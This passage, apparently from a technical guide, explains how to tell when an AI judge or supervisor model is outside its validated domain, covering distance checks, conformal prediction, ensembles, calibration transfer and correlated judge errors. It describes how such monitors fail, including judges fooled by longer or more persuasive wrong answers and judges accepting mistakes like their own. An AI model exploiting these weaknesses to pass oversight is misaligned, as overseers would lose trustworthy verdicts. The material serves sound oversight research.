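If $k$ is 1, a single odd reference case is enough to place every case near it inside the domain. A larger $k$ helps, but one threshold may still suit some regions badly, since a gap of 30 tokens between neighbouring answers might be unusually large for short replies and small for long reports. *Defining a novel k-nearest neighbours approach to assess the applicability domain* (Sahigara, Ballabio and colleagues, 2013) therefore gives each training case its own threshold.

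Kernel density estimation counts how much of the reference set lies nearby. It places a small hump, or kernel, on every reference case and adds up the humps. Schultz and colleagues use a kernel that falls to exactly zero at a fixed distance called the bandwidth, and they turn the density into a dissimilarity score:

$$d = 1 - \frac{\text{density at } x}{\text{highest density at any reference case}}$$

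A score of 0 means that the case is as well surrounded as the best-covered reference case, and 1 means that no reference case lies within one bandwidth. The table applies four scores to the judge tested on 50 answers of 200 tokens and 50 of 400, with a bandwidth of 50 tokens. (With a single feature, the convex hull is the same as the range.)

| Length of new answer | Range, 200–400 | Leverage, limit 0.06 | Mean distance to 5 nearest | Density score $d$ |
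|---|---|---|---|---|
| 210 | Inside | 0.02 | 10 | 0.04 |
| 300 | Inside | 0.01 | 100 | 1 |
| 430 | Outside | 0.03 | 30 | 0.36 |
| 1,200 | Outside | 0.82 | 800 | 1 |

Only the last two columns show that 300 tokens falls in a gap. The density score is the same at 300 and 1,200 tokens because it reaches its maximum once a case is out of reach of every kernel. The score also depends heavily on the bandwidth. If the bandwidth is 150 tokens instead of 50, the humps from the two groups overlap, and the density is higher in the untested middle than in either group.

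### Six checks on the same chemicals

Sahigara and colleagues compared these scores on a model that predicts how strongly chemicals accumulate in living things. The model was trained on 378 compounds, using five features. They applied each check to 95 compounds held out at random from the same collection and to 108 from a different one. For the distance scores, they set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the training compounds' distances. $Q^2$ measures accuracy on the compounds that passed, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the training average.

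| Check | Flagged, same collection (of 95) | $Q^2$ of the rest | Flagged, other collection (of 108) | $Q^2$ of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.797 | 0 | 0.616 |
| Ranges | 0 | 0.797 | 2 | 0.678 |
| Ranges, rotated axes | 2 | 0.804 | 3 | 0.688 |
| Convex hull | 22 | 0.789 | 31 | 0.721 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 6 | 0.791 | 5 | 0.624 |
| Five nearest neighbours | 8 | 0.797 | 13 | 0.745 |
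| Kernel density | 29 | 0.831 | 46 | 0.766 |

On the first collection, most of the checks helped little. The hull discarded almost a quarter of the compounds, and accuracy on the rest fell slightly. The checks were more useful on the second collection, which differed more from the training data. The nearest-neighbour check achieved most of kernel density's improvement there while discarding fewer than a third as many compounds. That ranking did not hold with a second model for the same property, where kernel density raised $Q^2$ on the other collection from 0.633 to 0.813 and nearest neighbours raised it only to 0.656.

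The threshold mattered as much as the score. Mahalanobis distance flagged none of the 95 compounds when the threshold was the greatest distance in the training set, six when it was the 95th percentile, and 21 when it was the average plus half a standard deviation. None of these thresholds depended on how accurate the model was at that distance. A 95th-percentile threshold, for example, will flag about one in twenty reference cases however well the model handles them.

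### Area of applicability

Environmental scientists have a method that links the threshold to a measured error. They often train a model on a few hundred field sites and use it to map a continent, including deserts or mountains unlike any of the sites. *Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2020) defines a model's area of applicability as the area where its cross-validation error holds on average.

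Their score, the dissimilarity index, is a nearest-neighbour distance with two adjustments. They put all features on the same scale and multiply each by its importance to the model, so that a difference in a feature the model hardly uses counts for little. Then they divide the distance to the nearest training case by the average distance between training cases:

$$DI = \frac{\text{distance to nearest training case}}{\text{average distance between training cases}}$$

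In their example, the nearest case is 2.46 away and the average distance is 2.29, which gives an index of 1.07.

The threshold comes from cross-validation. Modellers divide the data into parts, called folds, and predict each fold with a model trained on the others. Meyer and Pebesma compute each training case's index in the same way, using the distance to the nearest case in a different fold. Cross-validation has tested the model over these distances, so the error it measures should apply to new cases at similar distances.

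They tried this on 972 simulated maps of Europe, each based on 25 to 100 sample points, with the true value known everywhere. When they set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the training cases' indices, the error inside the area differed from the cross-validation error by only 0.002 on average. In the simulation they describe in detail, the mapped variable ran from 0 to 1. Errors were considerably higher outside the area.

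Current software instead sets the limit at the largest index among the training cases after removing outliers, according to CAST's *Area of Applicability* documentation. *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* (2026), which applies the method to the Carpathian mountains, sets the limit at the third quartile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range. If the middle half of the indices ran from 0.10 to 0.20, that limit would be 0.35.

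The choice of folds determines both the threshold and its associated error. Suppose a judge's tested answers cover eight topics. If the folds are random, the nearest answer in another fold will usually be on the same topic. The distances are short, the threshold is strict, and the error applies to new answers on old topics. If each fold is a whole topic, the distances are longer and the threshold is looser. The measured error will probably be higher, because it applies to topics the judge hasn't seen. An operator can use either pair of numbers, but combining the loose threshold with the low error would be misleading.

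### Testing on held-out groups

Environmental scientists have argued for years about which kind of fold to use. *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) cites a global map of soil worms. The model behind the map explained 46% of the variation when tested with random folds and 19% when the folds were separate regions. In the paper's own simulations of forest biomass in the Amazon basin, random folds gave over-optimistic results when the sample sites were clustered. Regional folds were too pessimistic unless the model had to predict for distant places.

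Some modellers who make maps recommend choosing cross-validation folds that match the intended use. They first measure how far the places to be mapped lie from the nearest sample site, then divide the sites so that the distances between folds are similar to those distances. An operator could do the same for an AI judge without labelling any new answers, because measuring how far this month's answers lie from the nearest tested ones doesn't require knowing whether the judge was right.

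Testing a domain check also requires held-out groups. If every held-out case resembles the reference set, nobody can tell whether the check would flag an unusual one. Schultz and colleagues sorted their data into two or three clusters by features, trained a model on all but one cluster, and tested it on the one left out. They repeated this with resampled data and added ordinary random folds to get predictions at many levels of dissimilarity from the training data.

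They used random forests, support vector machines, neural networks and linear regressions, averaging each of the last three over many copies. Of the five data sets, one was synthetic and the others covered the movement of impurity atoms through metals, the embrittlement of irradiated steel, the strength of steel alloys and the temperatures at which materials become superconducting.

Since there is no agreed definition of "inside", they tried four:

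- **Chemistry.** A material is inside if experts consider it similar to the training materials. A model trained on steel, for example, shouldn't be used on aluminium alloys.
- **Single errors.** A case is inside if the model's error on it is smaller than the average error from always guessing the mean.
- **Group errors.** The researchers sorted the cases by dissimilarity into ten groups. A group is inside if the model's typical error on it is smaller than the overall spread of the data.
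- **Error bars.** A group is inside if the model's stated uncertainty fits its actual errors better than the same error bar for every case would.

They then looked for the cutoff on $d$ that best reproduced each set of labels. Precision is the share of passed cases that really are inside, and recall is the share of inside cases that pass. F1 combines the two, with 1 as a perfect score:

$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

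| Definition of "inside" | Tests | Range of F1 | Tests with perfect F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 6 | 0.71–1.00 | 1 |
| Single errors | 20 | 0.65–0.95 | 0 |
| Group errors | 20 | 0.76–1.00 | 16 |
| Error bars | 20 | 0.00–1.00 | 9 |

The group-error results look best, but the researchers warn that they may be overfitted, because the same ten groups were used to choose the cutoff and to evaluate it. The single-error results don't depend on those groups, but they have a different problem. In 7 of those 20 tests, recall was 1.00 and precision equaled the share of all cases that were inside the domain, which means that the cutoff with the best F1 passed essentially every case. For one superconductor model, 62% of cases were inside, so a check that flagged nothing would still have an F1 of 0.77. When this happens, Schultz and colleagues recommend using a cutoff that guarantees a minimum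 precision instead.

A stricter cutoff can reject many materials that are inside the domain. In the test on impurities in metals, the cutoff with the highest F1 passed 80% of the materials inside the domain, but only 64% of the materials it passed were inside. Raising precision to 95% required lowering the cutoff from about 1 to 0.45, and then only 20% of the materials inside the domain passed.

Even so, dissimilarity did help predict error. In all 40 tests based on single or group errors, ranking cases by $d$ separated inside from outside better than the baseline of treating every case as inside. But the relationship holds only on average, and Khurshid and colleagues stress that a case with a low score can still have a larger error than one with a high score. A check also can't help if the model never learned its task. When Schultz and colleagues shuffled the right answers in the synthetic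 data, the model's errors were large at every distance, so no cutoff could help.

### The cost of wrongly passing a case

A domain check can flag a case the model would have handled well, which usually leads only to an extra review. It can also pass a case the model will get wrong, which leaves an unreliable verdict in use and makes it look validated.

The judge in the earlier example is right on 95% of cases inside its domain and 60% of those outside, and 60 of every hundred cases are inside. We assume that a human review costs $5 and is always correct. A moderate check passes 90% of the inside cases and 10% of the outside ones, while a strict check passes 50% of the inside cases and 2% of the outside ones. The last two columns give the total cost of reviews and wrong verdicts, first if a wrong verdict costs $50 and then if it costs $500.

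| Check | Cases passed | Wrong verdicts among them | Cost at $50 each | Cost at $500 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 19 | $950 | $9,500 |
| Moderate | 58 | 4.3 | $425 | $2,360 |
| Strict | 30.8 | 1.8 | $437 | $1,256 |

When a wrong verdict costs $50, the moderate check is slightly cheaper. At $500, the strict check costs about half as much as the moderate one. F1 doesn't include these costs, so it isn't enough to choose between the checks.

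Meng, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) used such a cutoff in *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening*, a large search for new materials whose surfaces release electrons very easily or hold them very tightly. The energy needed to remove an electron is called the work function. They trained a random forest on 58,332 calculated work functions and used the density score of Schultz and colleagues to decide which predictions to trust.

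Their own tests showed why they needed a check. The average error was 0.10 electronvolts with random folds and 0.12 on materials absent from training. When they trained only on values between 2 and 10 electronvolts and tested on more extreme ones, the error rose to 1.87. They wanted reliable candidates, so they set a stricter standard than Schultz and colleagues had. A group of cases counted as inside only if its typical error was less than about half the spread of the data, which put the cutoff at $d = 0.97$. About 10.5 million of roughly 11 million candidate surfaces passed.

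Meng and colleagues report that the check classified about 95.4% of cases correctly, with 84% correctly passed and 9.4% correctly flagged. Those two parts add up to 93.4%, so at least one of the three figures is wrong. The researchers also report a false positive rate of 0.64%, where a false positive is a case that passed but was outside the domain. However, the matrix behind these figures gives each entry as a share of all cases. If 0.64% of all cases were wrongly passed and 9.4% were correctly flagged, then about 10% of cases were outside the domain, and the check missed about 6% of those, ten times the stated rate.

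A 6% miss rate may be acceptable for this search, because more detailed calculations followed for the best candidates. A supervisor model often has no such second stage. The miss rate among outside cases is also the more useful number when the workload changes. With a tenth of cases outside, fewer than 1% of the passed cases are outside the domain. If half were outside and the check performed just as well on each kind of case, that figure would be about 6%.

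### Does every new case count as extrapolation?

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, raise an objection to any attempt to measure whether a case lies inside the domain. They argue that modern models almost never interpolate, if interpolation means prediction inside the convex hull of the training data, as many researchers define it.

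The researchers rely on a theorem about points drawn at random from a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the chance that a new point lies inside the convex hull of $N$ earlier ones approaches 1 if $N$ is greater than $2^{d/2}/d$, and 0 if it is smaller. In 100 dimensions, the threshold is about 11 trillion points. They found a similar pattern in real data when they took the features that a trained image network computes for a million photographs and checked whether 100,000 new photographs fell inside the hull. Using 10 of the network's 512 features, 90% did, compared with 26% using 20 features and 1% using 30.

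Yet image networks do very well on new photographs. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside the hull doesn't indicate poor performance. If they are right, a hull-based domain check for a model with many features would flag nearly every case, including those the model handles well.

*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) disputes part of this. Bonnasse-Gahot found most test cases inside the hull in the last hidden layer, where a network has already extracted what it needs for its decision. Nearness to the training data also tracked accuracy better than hull membership did. So whether a case counts as extrapolation in the geometric sense depends on the layer, and hull membership isn't very informative in any layer.

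The better reply is to define the domain by error, as the definition of a validated domain already does. A photograph can lie outside the hull of the training set but inside the validated domain if tests on similar photographs went well. Schultz and colleagues defined the domain by error in three of the four definitions they used. They labelled cases by the size of the errors or the quality of the error bars, and used geometry only to predict those labels.

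The operator doesn't know the model's error on a new case, so the case's distance from the validated cases has to stand in for it. Only tests on held-out groups can show how well distance predicts error.

Geometry can still help an operator decide what to test. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (Yousefzadeh, 2022) argues that it matters which feature a model extrapolates in. If a patient is older than anyone in a medical model's training data, a doctor can judge whether age is likely to matter for the treatment. Similarly, knowing that an answer is longer than any tested answer is more useful to a judge's operator than knowing that its distance is 0.83.

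### Features from language models

Length and number of steps leave out most of what makes an answer good. An alternative is an embedding, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a text. Schultz and colleagues suggest using neural networks' internal representations in this way, but they tested their method only on tables of well-defined features.

Embeddings often have thousands of dimensions, which makes distance less informative. If a case had $d$ independent, normally distributed features, the standard deviation of the squared distance between two random cases would be $\sqrt{2/d}$ of its mean. That is 100% for two features but 4.5% for 1,000, so almost every pair would then be about equally far apart. Real embeddings are less extreme because their features are correlated. Density estimates also work less well with many features. In a test by Schultz and colleagues, F1 was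 about 0.09 higher with 25 or 50 relevant features than with larger sets of up to 1,000.

A more serious problem is that cases close together in an embedding may not be alike in the ways that matter. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) found that in one published embedding of satellite images, a typical dimension was related to 12 of 20 kinds of land feature, such as water and cropland. When dimensions mix concepts, two unrelated places can end up close together. A model trained on forests might then be applied to farmland because its embedding is close enough to pass the domain check.

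Benson and colleagues tried to fix this with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an embedding as a small selection from a large set of more specific features. They compared how well distance ranked a model's errors before and after the rewriting, in 88 tests for each of two quantities, tree height and ground elevation. The rewritten features did better for tree height in 77 tests with one embedding and 75 with another, but brought no overall improvement for ground elevation. With one of the embeddings, a random, untrained set of features helped with tree height as much as the trained one. The researchers don't consider the method ready for practical use and advise checking any such distance against held-out errors for each new quantity. This suggests that an embedding distance that works when a supervisor model judges politeness may not work when it judges proofs, even on the same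 texts.

Text embeddings probably have a similar weakness, because two texts can be close for reasons, such as topic and style, that have little to do with whether a judge can assess them. A school exercise and an unsolved problem may be close because both are short questions about prime numbers. An easy sum written as a song could be far from every tested answer and still be easy to judge.

Results on supervisor models support the same conclusion. An embedding that captures meaning well would place paraphrases close to the originals, so a distance check would pass the paraphrases that Razin and colleagues' implicit reward models failed on. If a check responds mainly to topic, its score would also change little when stronger models answer the same questions, as in Singh and colleagues' experiments.

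Developers could instead measure distance using features from inside the supervisor model, which may reflect what it uses to reach its verdict. This should reduce the influence of inputs the model ignores, much as the importance weights do in the area of applicability. But a supervisor that can't follow an argument may represent a sound proof and a subtly broken one in nearly the same way. The measured distance would then be small even though the supervisor's verdicts on such proofs are unreliable.

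Measuring the distance between inputs cannot reveal a relation shift, as Benson and colleagues point out for maps. If the reference set contains a 2017 question asking who South Africa's president is, the same question today is at distance zero from it, even though the correct answer has changed.

Developers can add a feature that measures difficulty more directly. They might give each problem to several models of known strength and record how many reach the same final answer, or count the steps in the shortest solution found. The feature needs a large weight, because one number among 4,000 otherwise has almost no effect on the distance. To test the feature, developers can hold out the hardest fifth of the labelled problems, set the threshold on the rest, and count how many of the judge's errors on the held-out problems the check would have passed.

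## Why a supervisor's own confidence can fail outside its domain

Most supervisor models can produce a confidence estimate for each verdict. Sending every low-confidence verdict to a person can replace the domain check only if confidence is low on the verdicts that are wrong. Three common ways to measure confidence are the probability a model gives to its own answer, the disagreement among several models, and conformal prediction, which sets a margin of error from labelled cases.

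### Predicted probability

A judge choosing between answers A and B can score each one and convert the gap between the scores into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 6 gives 99.8%. The judge is calibrated if 73% of the verdicts it makes with 73% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level.

The formula does not lower the probability on unfamiliar cases, and the probability can easily rise. Suppose a judge has learned to favour longer answers, with each extra token adding 0.01 to the gap. In its tests, the two answers never differed by more than 100 tokens, so length moved the gap by at most 1. On a new workload, one answer is 600 tokens longer, so length adds 6 to the gap. The judge then prefers the longer answer with a probability of 99.8%, even if the two score the same on everything else.

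The judge must also divide its probability among a fixed list of options, none of which is that the input is unlike anything it was trained on. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained only on cats and dogs, which may confidently label an aeroplane a cat if the picture contains a feature that separates cats from dogs.

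In a test of 14 image classifiers, the confidence threshold was set so that 95% of familiar images passed. On average, more than 60% of images from unfamiliar categories passed too. The results were worse for BART, a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96.3% accurate on familiar data, but over 92% of the examples from each of two other collections passed the same kind of threshold.

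It may have been right to let some of those examples pass. One collection, SNLI, uses the same three labels as BART's training data, so BART could have labelled many of its sentences correctly. In the other, QNLI, the task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and none of BART's labels fits that task. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is therefore different from detecting errors. A supervisor can be right about an unfamiliar case and have good reason to be unsure about a familiar one, such as a photograph showing several objects when the classifier has to name one.

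Li and colleagues found a related problem with distances measured in a model's internal features. They trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used Mahalanobis distance to pick out pictures of dogs. The distance check had an AUROC of 0.537, where guessing gives 0.5. AUROC is the chance that a random unfamiliar case is rated more unusual than a random familiar one. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so it had not learned the features that separate them.

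### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of models that do the same job. Developers often train its members on the same data from different random starting points, hoping that they will agree where the data settle the answer and disagree elsewhere. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, describe how to split the total uncertainty into two parts. For a yes-or-no verdict, if member $i$ gives probability $p_i$ and the average is $\bar{p}$, then

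$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \underbrace{\text{average of } p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{ambiguity}} + \underbrace{\text{variance of } p_i}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

Here are three possible results from an ensemble of four judges:

| Probabilities that A is better | Average | Ambiguity | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |

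The average alone doesn't show whether a case is a close call, as in the top row, or one on which the judges learned different things. The bottom row could be either a correct verdict or a mistake all four judges share. If they all learned from the same training data to favour longer answers, they will all prefer the answer that is 600 tokens longer.

More training data can make this worse. As the data grow, the members converge on the same solution, and Li and colleagues point out that their disagreement then shrinks on unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones. In an experiment with a Bayesian classifier, which averages over many plausible settings of its final layer, they found that it became worse at spotting unfamiliar images as they gave it more familiar ones. Some developers train "repulsive" ensembles, which penalise members for being too similar. (Ensembles of reward models face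 an additional strain, because another model is training against their scores.)

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses labelled cases to put a margin of error around the output of any model, however poor. Suppose a judge grades answers from 0 to 100, and experts grade 99 of the same answers. The developers sort the 99 differences between the judge's grades and the experts' from smallest to largest. If the 90th is 12 points, they report each new grade as the judge's grade plus or minus 12.

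With $n$ labelled cases and a permitted error rate $\delta$, the margin is the $k$-th smallest difference, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$. The method then guarantees that

$$P(\text{right answer lies within the margin}) \geq 1 - \delta$$

The guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely. The new case's difference is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, and in 90 of them it is no larger than the margin. This holds regardless of how the judge works, although a bad judge gets a wide margin.

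The guarantee holds on average over all cases, so coverage can be poor on some kinds of case if it is better on others. Suppose that a fifth of the calibration answers are hard to grade. The judge's errors follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 5 points on ordinary answers and 15 on hard ones. A margin of 12 covers 98% of the ordinary answers but only 58% of the hard ones, which averages out to 90%. When hard answers become more common, coverage falls:

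| Share of hard answers | Coverage with a margin of 12 | Margin needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 12 |
| 40% | 82% | 17 |
| 60% | 74% | 21 |
| 100% | 58% | 25 |

Weighted conformal prediction tries to restore the guarantee by weighting each calibration case by how much more or less common its kind has become. If hard answers go from 20% to 60%, each hard case counts three times and each ordinary case counts as half. The margin rises to about 21, and coverage returns to 90%.

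To reweight the calibration set, the developers need to know how common each kind of case now is, which they can estimate from unlabelled inputs if they can recognise the kinds. They must also assume that the judge's errors on each kind are distributed as before, so the method handles an input shift but not a relation shift. Like any reweighting, it requires the calibration set to contain some cases of every kind. Uneven weights also reduce the effective sample size, which is usually measured as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. With 80 ordinary cases and 20 hard ones, the effective sample size is $100^2/200$, or only 50.

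*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) lists two other variants. Adaptive methods adjust the margin as new cases arrive with their right answers, so they need a continuing supply of labels. Label-shift methods assume that only the mix of right answers has changed. For example, a larger share of the answers may now be good, but good answers still look the same as before.

### Four methods outside the training range

Haußmann and colleagues compared several of these methods on a problem simple enough to plot. They trained models to predict a curve from points in a limited interval, then tested them inside and outside that interval. One model was a Gaussian process, which assumes a degree of smoothness and finds curves that fit the data. The others were a neural network with conformal prediction, a Bayesian neural network and a repulsive ensemble.

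The researchers checked the coverage of each method's intervals at 95% and other levels. Inside the training range, all four methods' intervals contained close to the intended share of points. When the test included points outside that range, all four clearly missed the intended coverage. The researchers also divided each error by the method's predicted standard deviation. The results should have a standard deviation of 1, and they did inside the range, but including the outside points made their distribution wider and distorted for every method.

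The formula for a Gaussian process shows why. Its variance at a new point $x_*$ is

$$\sigma_*^2 = k(x_*, x_*) - k_*^T (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_*$$

Here $k$ is the kernel, a function that sets how strongly the values at two points are related. $K$ contains the kernel values for pairs of training points, $k_*$ contains those between the new point and each training point, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. With most common kernels, $k_*$ shrinks to zero far from the data, leaving only $k(x_*, x_*)$. The modeller chose that number or fitted it inside the training range, so the width of the interval far outside that range reflects an assumption about the curve. Neural networks also depend on assumptions of this kind, but theirs are unstated.

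Splitting uncertainty into ambiguity and disagreement was also unreliable. In a second experiment, the researchers trained classifiers on two interlocking crescents of points after removing the points in a central square. A Bayesian network was correctly uncertain in the empty square, but the split classified this uncertainty as ambiguity rather than as a result of missing data. An operator who looked only at disagreement would have missed the gap.

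These are toy problems, and Haußmann and colleagues note that a well-chosen kernel can do better just outside the data. Schultz and colleagues worked with real materials and also treated unreliable error bars as one sign that a case lay outside a model's domain.

### Language-model judges on new tasks

Developers often correct a judge's confidence after training. Temperature scaling makes all its probabilities more or less extreme by one factor, and Platt scaling can also shift them up or down. Both methods need labelled cases. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested whether a correction fitted on one task works on another. On eight tasks, including school mathematics, summarising and programming, they had thirteen judges state the probability that an answer was correct, and they examined 1,176 such transfers.

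The results were scored with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and a judge that always output 50% would score 0.25. The table covers the eight smallest judges, which have between 1 and 7 billion parameters.

| Correction | Average Brier score on the new task | Transfers made worse |
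|---|---|---|
| None | 0.414 | – |
| Platt scaling, fitted on one old task | 0.362 | 34% |
| The same, weighted towards the new task | 0.362 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on one old task | 0.267 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on the seven other tasks | 0.251 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on 16 labels from the new task | 0.243 | 9% |

Without correction, these judges' probabilities were much worse than always answering 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. Their average score fell slightly below 0.25 only after correction with sixteen labels from the new task.

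Stronger judges started out better calibrated, so a correction fitted on an old task could do them more harm. Four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters averaged 0.299 without correction (lower is better), and Platt scaling fitted on an old task made 55% of their transfers worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, scored 0.232 without correction, 0.284 with Platt scaling from an old task and 0.180 with Platt scaling from 16 new labels. Each task had only 40 questions, so the results for individual transfers are noisy, but new labels also did better when the researchers repeated the test on answers from a different chatbot.

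Weighting had no effect on these tasks because they had almost no overlap. A simple classifier could tell two tasks apart almost perfectly by their wording, so no old cases were similar enough to the new ones to be given extra weight. Weighting does work in principle. When Afrin and Shihab constructed an input shift with known weights, weights estimated from the data improved the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, as much as the true weights did.

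Temperature scaling also leaves the verdicts in the same order of confidence, so an operator who sends the least confident tenth to a person will send the same cases with or without it. That order was not very informative, since correct answers received higher probabilities than wrong ones only 61% of the time on average.

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, looked for better signals of whether a judge is right. They had two language models judge their own programs and checked the verdicts with software tests. For one of the models, gpt-oss-20b, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the judge's internal activations, to predict whether its verdicts on competitive programming problems were right. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.83 on problems of the same kind but only 0.48 on practical programming tasks, slightly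 worse than guessing. The probability the model gave its verdict was a consistently weak predictor, with AUROCs of 0.57 and 0.60.

Scores dropped less when only the programming language changed. For the other model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, an ordinary probe's score fell from 0.76 to 0.67, while the score of a probe restricted to the part of the activations that controls the verdict fell only to 0.73. The restricted probe's advantage did not carry over reliably to gpt-oss-20b or to new kinds of task. Campos and colleagues also measured how much a model's repeated attempts at a problem resembled one another. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, this measure was no better than chance at predicting which competitive problems the model could solve.

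### Agreement among models with the same blind spots

Many developers use a panel of different models instead of several copies of one. When three judges are each wrong on 10% of cases, all three will be wrong on 0.1% of cases if their errors are independent, but on 10% if a shared blind spot makes them err on the same cases.

Researchers express the difference as an effective number of judges. With $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$,

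$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine language models, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation, $\rho$, could not raise that number above $1/\rho$, or about 2.6. All nine were right on 290 of 1,000 items and wrong on 51, but if their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. Similarly, in *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judges built from various models and prompts were worth about 2.6 independent judges, and in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.5.

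A panel can still be more accurate than its members, as in *SynthAVE*, but a majority vote can also do worse than the best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), fifteen models voting together answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the vote often favoured it.

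Choosing models from different companies reduces shared errors somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also links shared mistakes to having the same developer, a similar size or the same architecture. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies. The correlation among human forecasters is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

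Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy, since two very accurate models will agree on most questions whatever mistakes they make. They call it CAPA:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that two models pick the same option, based on the probabilities they give every option. The expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often independent models with the same accuracy would agree. For example, two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would by chance both be right on 64% and pick the same wrong option on another 1.3%, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.653. If they actually agree on 80%, $\kappa_p$ is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.42. A $\kappa_p$ of 0 means the models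 agree no more than chance, and 1 means they agree completely.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Mistakes were more alike among the more accurate models. Harder questions explained little of this trend. The researchers did not establish its cause, but training on much of the same text is a plausible one.

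They also had nine judges mark the answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because the more similar models were often more accurate, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the smaller Qwen model had scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41%, compared with 51% for the Llama model).

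In another experiment, larger models trained on smaller models' labels improved more when the two models' mistakes had been less similar before training. These results are all correlations, and CAPA does not yet cover free-text answers. If the results hold more generally, a judge will tend to accept the mistakes it would have made itself, and a second judge is likely to accept many of the same ones.

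### What inputs alone cannot reveal

Like distance checks, all three measures of confidence would fail to detect that the answer to the question about South Africa's president has changed. Judges trained in 2017 would each give "Jacob Zuma" a high probability, and they would all agree. A conformal margin calibrated on 2017 labels would be narrow.

Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can guarantee calibration in a new setting without either labels from that setting or an assumption about how the right answers could have changed. Garg and colleagues proved the same for accuracy. Suppose every new case looks the same and gets the same score from the judge. A quarter of the verdicts might be right, or three quarters might be. A procedure that uses only the new inputs and scores, along with any amount of old labelled data, must report the same confidence either way. If it reports 50%, it is off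 by 25 percentage points in both situations, and any other figure is further off in one of them.

Correcting for a judge's known error rates can fail when the judge grades a new chatbot. Suppose a judge approves 90% of a chatbot's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. If it approves 62% of all the answers, a developer can work out that (0.62 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20), or 60%, are right. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) assumes that the judge's approval rates for right and wrong answers stay the same, even if the share of right answers changes. But a new chatbot might write more persuasively, so that the judge approves 40% of its wrong answers. If 60% of its answers are still right, the judge will approve 70% of them all, and the same formula will estimate that 71% are right. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that even moderate changes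 of this kind can distort such estimates, especially comparisons between chatbots.

The new chatbot's style may cause an input shift or a relation shift, depending on what counts as the input. If the input includes the answer, a persuasive wrong answer may just be an unfamiliar input. If only prompts and scores are compared, the prompts are the same as before, but a given score now corresponds to a different level of quality. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) recommends labelling some of each new chatbot's answers and checking whether the average difference between true and predicted quality is zero. If it isn't, the developer should recalibrate the judge or stop reporting absolute quality.

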